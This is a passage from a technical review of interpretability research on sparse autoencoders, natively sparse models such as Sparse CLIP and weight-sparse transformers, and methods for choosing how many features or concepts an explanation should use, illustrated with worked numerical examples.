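In a larger experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial activations from 50 features, with an average of 11 active at once. They trained SAEs to use 5, 11 or 18 features per input. The SAE using 11 learned all the features correctly. The one using 18 learned some mixtures of features but still got many features right. The one using 5 got every feature at least partly wrong.

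With five active features, the SAE with wrong features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct ones. The correct SAE would therefore look worse on a plot of error against sparsity. Wrong features were also hard to correct later in training. When training began with two active features and gradually moved to 11, many features remained wrong, whereas an SAE that began with 20 and moved to 11 learned the correct ones.

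### Finding out whether L0 is too low

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. Mixed features tend to share parts of their directions. The test measures this as the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the dictionary's $n$ directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

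In the bird example, the correct features are at right angles, so this value is 0. With the mixed feature it is 0.55. In the artificial data with 50 features, the value was lowest when the SAE used the true number of active features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average similarity began to rise sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of features also detected known concepts best around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most have too few active features.

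There may be no single correct L0 for a real model. In one Gemma SAE, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the artificial data, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the dictionary from 50 features to 25. They recommend the similarity test mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, and advise combining it with other tests.

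If clean features require about 200 active features per token, the full list is far too long for most readers. They would need a selection like the one Kharlapenko and colleagues made for task vectors.

### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail to become active on examples that fit its description. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". But the SAE can represent the word with one feature instead of two if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the "snake" feature. The "starts with S" feature then stays inactive on "snake". This is called feature absorption because the specific feature absorbs part of the general one.

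If the two original directions are at right angles and each has a weight of 1, the combined feature reconstructs their sum exactly with a weight of √2, or about 1.41. The L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41 without increasing reconstruction error, so training favors absorption.

The shorter explanation is misleading. Someone who saw that "starts with S" was inactive might conclude that the model didn't represent the first letter of "snake", although the information is still in the reconstruction. The description "words that start with S" might also seem accurate in most tests, because only certain words are exceptions. *A is for Absorption* showed that this problem occurs in practice with first-letter features in language models.

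Absorption usually involves a specific feature that almost always implies a general one, as "snake" implies "starts with S". The mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe can occur with much weaker correlations if L0 is too low. In the bird example, the SAE could also merge the two concepts completely, as with the shapes and colours described earlier, by learning "plain bird" and "bird with striped wing".

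### Short lists of the most important features

Another way to shorten an explanation is to keep only the features that matter most to the model's performance. Researchers can rank features by removing each one from the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rises. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that which features rank highest can depend on the random starting point of training.

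Researchers trained several SAEs on the same data and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five of the ten language models they studied, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had, on average, no match in another SAE. Of 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

The cause is a few extremely large values in the activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can represent this direction with one feature or with several that partly cancel out. Suppose $p$ is the main direction and $q$ is an unrelated direction at right angles to it. The SAE can rebuild $p$ from features along $p + q$ and $p - q$, because the $q$ parts cancel. Removing the first feature leaves ½$p$ − ½$q$, so the reconstruction loses half of $p$ and gains a false $q$ component. The removed feature therefore seems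 very important, although another SAE could use a different $q$.

The same large direction can hide reconstruction errors. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had matches in other SAEs, compared with 4% to 39.5% without this step.

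Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the main direction is less dominant, do not have this problem, as 87% and 92% of their top 50 features, respectively, had matches. A short list of "most important" features still needs this check before anyone relies on it, because features that are easy to read may reflect chance in training.

### Interpretability scores and steering

Researchers may also want clear features because they expect them to be more useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation for steering, which means strengthening a feature to change what a language model writes. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, across three models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels.

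They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and then tried to steer the model with 100 of its features. Another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the feature's concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings.

Interpretability and steering had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298. In other words, if we compare two of the SAEs at random, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better at steering about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The relationship varied with the number of active features:

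| Active features (approximate) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Interpretability seems to predict steering scores better for sparser SAEs. But each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at 50 active features is clearly different from zero. The six correlations average 0.17, well below the overall correlation of 0.298, so some of the overall correlation may arise because sparsity affects both scores.

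Wang and colleagues also found that many features were poor at steering. They selected the features that, when strengthened, most changed the model's confidence about its next token. Selecting these features raised average steering scores on the three models from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale of 0 to 2. An SAE's interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how much its steering score improved.

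Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness are even less closely linked among the best steering features. Their result doesn't fully support this, because they measured the percentage improvement rather than the final steering score. If selection raised one SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2, both would gain 100%, but the first would still score twice as high. The study also tested SAE features only for steering, so interpretability could still be more strongly linked to how well people can predict a model's behavior or find its errors.

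## Training models and dictionaries to lose less

Most of the explanations so far describe a network that had already finished training. That training did not reward activations that a few features could describe. Part of the performance loss may therefore come from fitting the explanation afterwards, rather than from limiting it to a few features. Researchers have tried to reduce this part of the loss by training the network or the dictionary differently.

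Changing k or the sparsity penalty only selects another point on the curve of accuracy against explanation length. A method improves the curve if it keeps more accuracy at the same length. Larger models are usually more accurate anyway, so a fair comparison must also account for compute.

### When interpretability has to cost accuracy

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) describe a widespread assumption that enforcing sparsity during training lowers accuracy. For the opposite view, they cite Cynthia Rudin (2019), who urges researchers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data, where each input, such as age or blood pressure, already means something to a person. She also argues that when many different models are about equally accurate, at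 least one is likely to be interpretable.

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Choosing an interpretable model then means giving up some accuracy.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse when there is a price to pay. They don't define interpretability. They treat it as a restriction on the set of models $\mathcal{H}$ from which a learner picks the one with the lowest training error, $\hat{h}$. In standard learning theory, the expected error $R$ of the chosen model has two parts:

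$$R(\hat{h}) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) + \Big(R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)\Big)$$

The first part is the error of the best model in the set. The second is the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. Restricting the set cannot reduce the first part, but it often reduces the second.

Suppose the best of all models has an error of 4% and the best interpretable model has an error of 6%. Training on a small dataset might add 5 points of error when choosing from all models and 1 point when choosing only from interpretable ones. The interpretable model would then have an error of 7%, against 9% for the other. With unlimited data, both added errors would disappear and the interpretable model would be 2 points worse. If the best of all models were interpretable, restricting the choice to interpretable models would not increase the error at any amount of data. The sparse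 classifier for insulting comments, which was more accurate than the dense one, may be a case where the restriction helped.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks. Random forests, the best opaque method, beat the main interpretable method by less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC on average. The review calls this penalty limited, but an AUC gap close to 0.1 would be almost a fifth of the range between guessing and perfect ranking.

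These results don't settle whether neural networks that process images or text can learn readable features without losing accuracy. Such networks have to learn their own features, since a single pixel means little to a person. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Neurons are the model's own units, so using them avoids reconstruction error. This is one reason to think that SAEs add to the loss in performance, although neurons may still be harder to understand than SAE features.

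### Training CLIP to produce sparse vectors

Qin and colleagues greatly increased the number of values in CLIP's final layer and added a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They added no reconstruction loss and kept CLIP's usual training objective, which makes an image's vector similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions.

These changes are enough to produce sparse vectors. Without negative entries, two vectors can have a similarity of zero only if no feature is active in both, whereas vectors with negative entries, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), can have a similarity of zero while using all the same positions. Training therefore pushes unrelated images and captions onto different features, which requires many features. In trials on 15 million image–caption pairs, the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, but adding dimensions raised it. An L1 penalty or TopK with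 k = 512 gave clearly lower accuracy than the ReLU. Qin and colleagues suggest that those methods force the vectors to be sparse too early in training.

The number of active features depends on a scale by which CLIP multiplies similarities before turning them into probabilities. A difference of 0.1 in similarity gives odds of about 148 to 1 with a scale of 50, but only about 7 to 1 with a scale of 20. Capping the scale at a lower value reduced the number of active features. Qin and colleagues don't have a complete explanation, but it may be because unrelated vectors then have to be further apart to get the same odds. A cap of 20 lowered accuracy substantially, so the sparse version still has a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

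They then trained full-size models on 2.2 billion pairs, using vectors of 55,296 features instead of 768 numbers. The table compares a dense model with two sparse ones, whose scales were capped at 50 and 40.

| Test | Dense | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active values per ImageNet image | 768 | 469 | 344 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six general classification tests, including ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
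| Average of six fine-grained classification tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Classifying objects inside marked boxes | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the image that matches a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption that matches an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The sparse models classify about as well as the dense one, but are two to six points worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models focus on the main subject of an image, while the captions in this test usually mention several subjects.

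Fewer than 1% of the sparse features are active on an image, but that is still 344 to 469 features, about half as many numbers as the dense vector contains. The sparse explanation is not much shorter, but each number in it is more likely to have a meaning. SpLiCE explains a CLIP vector with 10 to 30 words, and these experiments don't show whether a natively sparse model could keep its accuracy with that few active features.

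These results also don't establish that sparse training is better than adding an SAE later. The SAE in the comparison had about 916 active features per ImageNet image and lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 56.6% on the general tests and from 71.1% to 69.5% on the fine-grained ones. But it was applied to a smaller CLIP model from OpenAI, so the difference between the two methods may not come from when the sparsity was introduced. A direct test would be to train an SAE on the dense model in the table, with the same number of active features.

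Sparse CLIP therefore probably improves the trade-off for classification, but only at several hundred active features. It also requires training CLIP from scratch, whereas an SAE can use an existing model. The larger final layer adds 14% to the image network's parameters, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these may account for some of the accuracy. Memory limited the layer's size more than parameter count did, since 55,296 features were the most they could fit on 80 GB GPUs.

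The main test of interpretability was automated. For each feature, the researchers used OpenAI's original CLIP to measure how similar the images that activate it are to one another, then averaged the results. They call this average Clarity, but it is unrelated to Panousis and Marcos's measure of the same name. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559, the SAE 0.519 and a baseline for the whole dataset 0.485. A feature can be hard to name even when its images are similar, or easy to name when they differ. For example, one feature responded to British money, buildings and food, which look very different but are easy to describe together.

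Images and captions activate the same features in Sparse CLIP, so the researchers could name features without a language model. They ran 98,619 words through the text network and named each feature after the words that activated it most. The researchers judged that the words matched the images well for most features. Some features still mixed concepts, such as the dog rose and its fruit.

### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

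Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories and allowed only the K strongest neurons in each MLP layer to be active. They trained 35 models with different widths and values of K, and found that the loss followed

$$\mathcal{L}(M, K) = 1.696\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. At a fixed width, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. Sparsity therefore moves the model along the curve, and extra width moves the curve.

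The main sparse model, with K = 8, needs 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, add width with little extra compute. But their own model has to score all 8,192 neurons before choosing eight, so it doesn't yet have this advantage.

In automated scoring of 100 neurons from each model, GPT-4o-mini, used as the reader, was 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% accurate for the dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 67%, so the gain came mainly from sparsity. The researchers also inspected 20 of the sparse model's neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

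A small number of neurons was often enough to reproduce a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons met the same standard, and the median was 12. The results may not carry over to larger models, since the models tested have only five layers and predict very simple text.

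### Setting most of the weights to zero

When activations are sparse, few neurons are active at once, but each neuron can still have thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started dense and became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

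The measure of interpretability is the size of a circuit, the part of the model that performs one task. There were 20 tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers:

1. gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes) a switch, and fixed the activation of any switched-off node at its average over the training data;
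2. trained the switches to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes as possible;
3. found the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer;
4. counted the circuit's edges, which are the non-zero weights between its nodes.

They then took the geometric mean over the tasks, which limits the influence of one very large circuit. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary average of 505.

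Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same made it more capable and its circuits smaller. The larger model has more possible places for its connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

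Larger models therefore improve the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. One reason is that GPUs are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that can handle scattered weights. Interpretability now mostly requires extra compute rather than a loss of accuracy, though a dense model given the same compute would be far more capable.

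Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to reach the capabilities of leading models, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists scale and compute as limits. In a comment on *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

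One way to avoid replacing the dense model is to train a weight-sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's feature for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Bridges could bring some of the benefits of weight sparsity to existing models, but the explanation is again added after training.

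### Whether people can understand the circuits

Edge counts don't measure understanding, so the researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, and no outside readers took part.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string, so the model produces the right closing mark.

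Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so the signal should get weaker as a list gets longer. From this, the researchers predicted that the full model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small edge count, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen. However, the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out other components with 1,217 more.

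To find out whether the exact strength of each node's activation mattered, the researchers replaced it with one of two values, "on" or "off". Among models of the same total size, this worked better in those with more non-zero weights, even though their circuits were larger. A reader of a small circuit may therefore still have to keep track of how strongly each node is activated. One node in the bracket circuit, for instance, has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

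A circuit may also give the right answers without showing how the full model gets them. The search rewards any set of nodes that performs the task, so it could find a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on. Removing a circuit's nodes severely harmed the model's performance, which shows that the nodes matter but not that they work the same way when the rest of the model is active. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts instead of an average. Jacob Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations.

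In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid searching for circuits by testing one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this undoes at least 75% of the harm, if restoring the weight everywhere else undoes no more than 25% of it, and if the rule covers at most half of the text. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule that passed was that the current word is "import" or "from".

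On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in the OpenAI model passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. These models also differ in size and training data. In a closer comparison, between two models by Drori with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change how the models ranked. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

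### One dictionary at several sizes

Training a sparse model from scratch is rarely practical for someone who wants to explain an existing one. Matryoshka SAEs leave the model unchanged and train the dictionary so that its first few thousand features also work as a smaller dictionary. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, training minimises the sum of the errors at several sizes:

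$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

Training does not order an ordinary SAE's features by usefulness, so its first 1,000 features are an arbitrary selection. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation as well as possible from its first 1,000 features alone, which favours general features among them.

This also discourages feature absorption. In the earlier "snake" example, suppose the general feature, "starts with S", is in the small dictionary and "snake" is only in the large one. With correct features, the squared error is 1 for the small dictionary and 0 for the large one. If "snake" absorbs the general feature, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its error rises to 2. Absorption reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ, so the nested loss favours the correct features in this example unless λ is above about 1.7.

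The benefit of nested training depends on the measure. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction at a given L0 than other designs, but the best scores on five of their eight measures, especially between 40 and 200 active features. Several of these measures matter more in practice than reconstruction does. The extra compute can be modest, because each larger reconstruction can start from the smaller one. These tests used language models and probes as judges, not people.

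A Matryoshka SAE changes the size of the dictionary, but a reader may instead want to change the number of active features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that SAEs with a fixed k often get worse when k changes after training. Its alternative, MP-SAE, builds greedy pursuit into the encoder, without refitting the earlier weights. If a step adds a feature $d$ of length one when the remainder is $r$, the squared error becomes

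$$\|r\|_2^2 - (d \cdot r)^2$$

so adding a feature can never increase the error. In the first bird example, it falls from 42 to 6 and then to 2. A reader can stop after any number of features without retraining the SAE.

This order also suits concepts that form a hierarchy. Once the encoder has subtracted "bird", a feature for gulls only has to describe how gulls differ from other birds. On artificial data with such a hierarchy, MP-SAE recovered the structure better than other SAEs, including a Matryoshka design. But each new feature requires another comparison with the dictionary, so a simple implementation needs about 50 passes for 50 features, while an ordinary encoder needs one. The guarantee covers only reconstruction error, so an added feature could still make a classifier's answer worse or be impossible to name.

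*Beyond Matryoshka*, a 2025 paper, applies similar ideas to search with a method called contrastive sparse representation. Earlier Matryoshka methods trained a whole model so that users could shorten its dense vectors by cutting off the end. The newer method leaves the model unchanged and trains a small autoencoder to make its vectors sparse, using a reconstruction loss and a contrastive loss that keeps related items close together. Users can then choose how many features to keep active. The method aims to make search use less computation while keeping it accurate. Good search results would therefore show that the sparse vectors preserve useful information, but not that a person could understand their features.

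## Choosing the number of features for a given use

Researchers often choose the number of features or concepts by habit or judgement. Earlier methods for finding concepts in image classifiers commonly used 10 or 25 concepts, which *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) calls arbitrary. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses 32 active features because they gave "a favorable balance" of sparsity, reconstruction and classification accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a range of 50 to 150 as a compromise between several tests. Someone with a particular use in mind can choose better by measuring what that use needs.

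### A selection procedure

1. Write down who will read the explanation and what they will decide with it.
2. Establish whether the model predicts from the explanation or the explanation only describes the model.
3. Measure accuracy and readability at several values of k on held-out data (data that played no part in training), and calculate an interval for each result.
4. Choose k with a rule agreed on before seeing the results.
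5. Test the chosen k on new data, with separate results for rare and costly cases.

Shortening an explanation that only describes the model doesn't change the model's accuracy, so we have to measure how often readers reach the right conclusion, for example how often they find a fault that researchers planted.

Confidence intervals matter because neighbouring values of k often give similar results. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 cases, a classifier with 20 concepts gets 92.5% right and one with 40 gets 92.8% right. If only the first classifier is right on 20 cases and only the second is right on 23, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, so the data don't show which is more accurate. *ConSim* (2025), which measures how well concepts help a reader predict a classifier, chose among seven numbers of concepts between 3 and 500 using two sets of 40 samples.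 With 40 samples, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance can easily affect the choice.

Readability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because accuracy alone may not show when to stop adding features. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) varied the number of concepts from 10 to 50 and found that task performance hardly changed, but that above 20 the concepts became less meaningful and harder to tell apart.

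A longer list of concepts can also add few correct ones. In an example from Panousis and Marcos, people had marked 13 concepts in a picture of shrubland. One model activated 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another activated 54, 11 of them correct. A reader of the second list would go through 34 more concepts to find one more correct one. The models also scored and selected concepts differently, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

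A test set needs enough examples of rare cases to reveal failures. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 60 cases of a rare disease, its true error rate on that disease could still be almost 5%. If the disease affected 1% of patients, a random test set of 1,000 images would contain only about ten cases, so researchers usually have to collect them separately.

### Limiting the accuracy lost

One rule is to take the sparsest explanation that keeps the loss of accuracy within a set limit. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used this rule in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, where the explanations were selected pixels or image patches. They allowed a loss of 5% relative to a model that used all its inputs. They evidently meant percentage points, because the lowest accuracy they accepted was 92.8% for handwritten digits, against 97.8% with all inputs, and 73.0% for chest X-rays, against 78.0%.

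The same five-point loss in accuracy is proportionally larger on the X-rays. The task was to detect an enlarged heart, which about half of the images showed, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Five points are 18% of the full model's above-chance accuracy on this task, but less than 6% on the ten digits.

The exact wording of the limit on accuracy loss can change how many features are chosen. In an invented example, a model that predicts from k concepts has an accuracy of 88% with 5 concepts, 91% with 10, 92.5% with 20 and 92.8% with 40, while a classifier on the full activation reaches 93%. Allowing a loss of five points gives k = 5. Keeping 95% of the full accuracy requires 88.35%, which gives k = 10. Allowing a loss of one point gives k = 20.

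A limit on accuracy loss can also select a worthless explanation. L2X, one of the methods that Jethani and colleagues tested, trains two networks together. A selector chooses pixels, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on the digits with a single pixel, so the rule gave k = 1. But one pixel contains very little information about a digit. The selector had in effect classified the image itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose, for example by using one position for every 3 and another for every 7.

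Jethani and colleagues tested for this by training a separate classifier on random selections of pixels, which can't contain such a code. It classified only 11.4% of the images correctly from L2X's selections, about as often as guessing. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections from the start. Its selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the separate classifier. Two radiologists who ranked four methods' explanations of chest X-rays gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. Concept bottleneck models with learned selection may leak the class in the same way, so an accuracy limit needs the same kind of independent test.

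### Finding the bend in the curve

Another rule is to plot accuracy or fidelity against k and choose the k where the curve bends, because further items add little. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* tests how well a weighted sum of concept scores reproduces a classifier's outputs as the number of concepts grows. Only two of the seven methods it compares improved steadily and then levelled off, so the rule gives a clear answer only for those two. Four others improved slightly or got worse on at least one measure, and SAEs improved at first and then fluctuated.

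The location of the bend can depend on the scale of the horizontal axis, even when the curve is smooth. Suppose we define the bend as the point furthest above a straight line between the ends of the curve. With the invented accuracies above, the bend is at k = 20 on a linear scale and at k = 10 on a logarithmic one.

The bend doesn't show whether the remaining loss is acceptable or whether the reader can handle that many features. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy on three image datasets levelled off at about 300 concepts in the whole model, but 50 gave reasonable accuracy. Someone who has to check every concept by hand might prefer 50. The bend is most useful for deciding which values of k to examine more closely.

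### Minimising the expected cost

If we can put prices on errors and reading time, we can choose the k with the lowest total cost:

$$C(k) = N\,e\,\big(1 - A(k)\big) + R\,w\,t(k)$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions, $e$ the cost of an error, $A(k)$ the accuracy, $R$ the number of explanations that people read, $w$ the cost of a minute of their time and $t(k)$ the reading time in minutes.

Suppose the invented model makes 10,000 decisions and each error costs 20 euros. Reading an explanation with k features takes 20 + 6k seconds, and the reader's time costs one euro a minute. The table gives the costs in euros.

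| k | Accuracy | Cost of errors | Reading one explanation | Total if people read 500 | Total if people read 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 24,000 | 0.83 | 24,417 | 28,167 |
| 10 | 91% | 18,000 | 1.33 | 18,667 | **24,667** |
| 20 | 92.5% | 15,000 | 2.33 | **16,167** | 26,667 |
| 40 | 92.8% | 14,400 | 4.33 | 16,567 | 36,067 |

k = 20 is cheapest when people read 500 explanations, and k = 10 is cheapest when they read 5,000. Going from 10 to 20 concepts saves 3,000 euros in errors but adds one euro to the cost of reading each explanation, so k = 10 becomes cheaper than k = 20 above 3,000 explanations. Below 300 explanations, k = 40 would be cheapest. The five-point limit, which gave k = 5, would cost 8,250 euros more than k = 20 at 500 explanations.

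The calculation is only as reliable as the accuracies it uses. One percentage point of accuracy is worth 2,000 euros here, so the 1.3-point margin in the earlier comparison of 20 and 40 concepts is worth 2,600 euros. The two options differ by only 400 euros at 500 readings, so a test on 1,000 cases can't settle which is cheaper.

The formula also leaves out the errors that readers correct. If they read 5,000 explanations chosen at random, they see half of the model's errors. If they correct 20% of those with 10 concepts, the total for k = 10 falls to 22,867 euros. For k = 20 to become cheaper, readers given 20 concepts would have to correct more than about half of the errors they see. We can't assume that longer explanations help that much. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected fewer of its large mistakes. Readers may also overrule correct predictions,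 which adds to the cost.

Assigning the same cost to every error can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 decisions are of a rare kind in which an error costs 1,000 euros instead of 20, and accuracy on them is 60% with 10 concepts and 80% with 20. The smaller model makes 20 more of these errors. At an extra 980 euros each, they add 19,600 euros to its cost relative to the larger model, far more than the 2,000 euros it saved when 5,000 explanations were read.

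If the explanation only describes the model, the model's errors do the same harm at every k, so the formula would always give the shortest list. The first term should then measure the harm done by readers' wrong conclusions.

### Showing few items and computing with many

A model can use more concepts than it shows a person. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) displays only the concepts that contribute most to a decision. In *ConSim*, the best number of concepts was often very high, which the paper attributes to showing readers only the most important ones.

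The risk is that concepts the reader doesn't see decide the outcome. Because the top five concepts often failed to reproduce the predictions of dense classifiers, *VLG-CBM* recommends limiting the concepts during training. If that costs too much accuracy, the alternative is to keep the larger model and report how much the short list omits. With $c_i$ as the contribution of item $i$ and $S$ as the set of items shown,

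$$\text{omitted share} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in S} |c_i|}{\sum_i |c_i|}$$

The absolute values are necessary because omitted contributions can cancel out. Suppose two concepts contribute 3 and 2 to a score, ten others contribute 0.4 each, and another ten contribute −0.4 each. The total is 5, and the top two concepts also add up to 5, so they seem to explain the whole score. But the absolute values add up to 13, and the top two concepts leave out 8 of that, or 62%. On a slightly different input, the 20 small contributions might not cancel.

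A sum of concept contributions should also include whatever the concepts don't cover. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model in which the score of every output token is exactly the sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The paper explains a passage by adding up each concept's contributions, and the residual's, over the tokens in that passage.

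A residual can determine the output even when it is the smaller part of the score. Suppose token A gets 6 points from known concepts, 1 from unknown concepts and 3 from the residual, while token B gets 6.5, 1 and 1. The model outputs A because its total is 10 and B's is 8.5. The known concepts favour B, so a list of them could not explain the choice. A useful report would give the omitted share of the score and say whether the items shown would produce the same output by themselves.

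When an explanation only describes an activation, the unexplained variance can measure the share it omits. If this share is large, readers can ask for more features, provided the dictionary supports explanations of different lengths, for example by building a code one feature at a time.

### Debugging a classifier

A developer who wants to know why a classifier fails usually has to check every concept that a class relies on, so a small number per class is a sensible start. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with five concepts per class in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained their concept model, DN-CBM, to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training images, every land bird was on land and every water bird was on water, so the classifier could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The test images also included land birds on water and water birds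 on land.

The table gives the model's accuracy before and after each of two edits. One edit kept only the concepts related to birds, and the other removed only those concepts.

| Test images | Original | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
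| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

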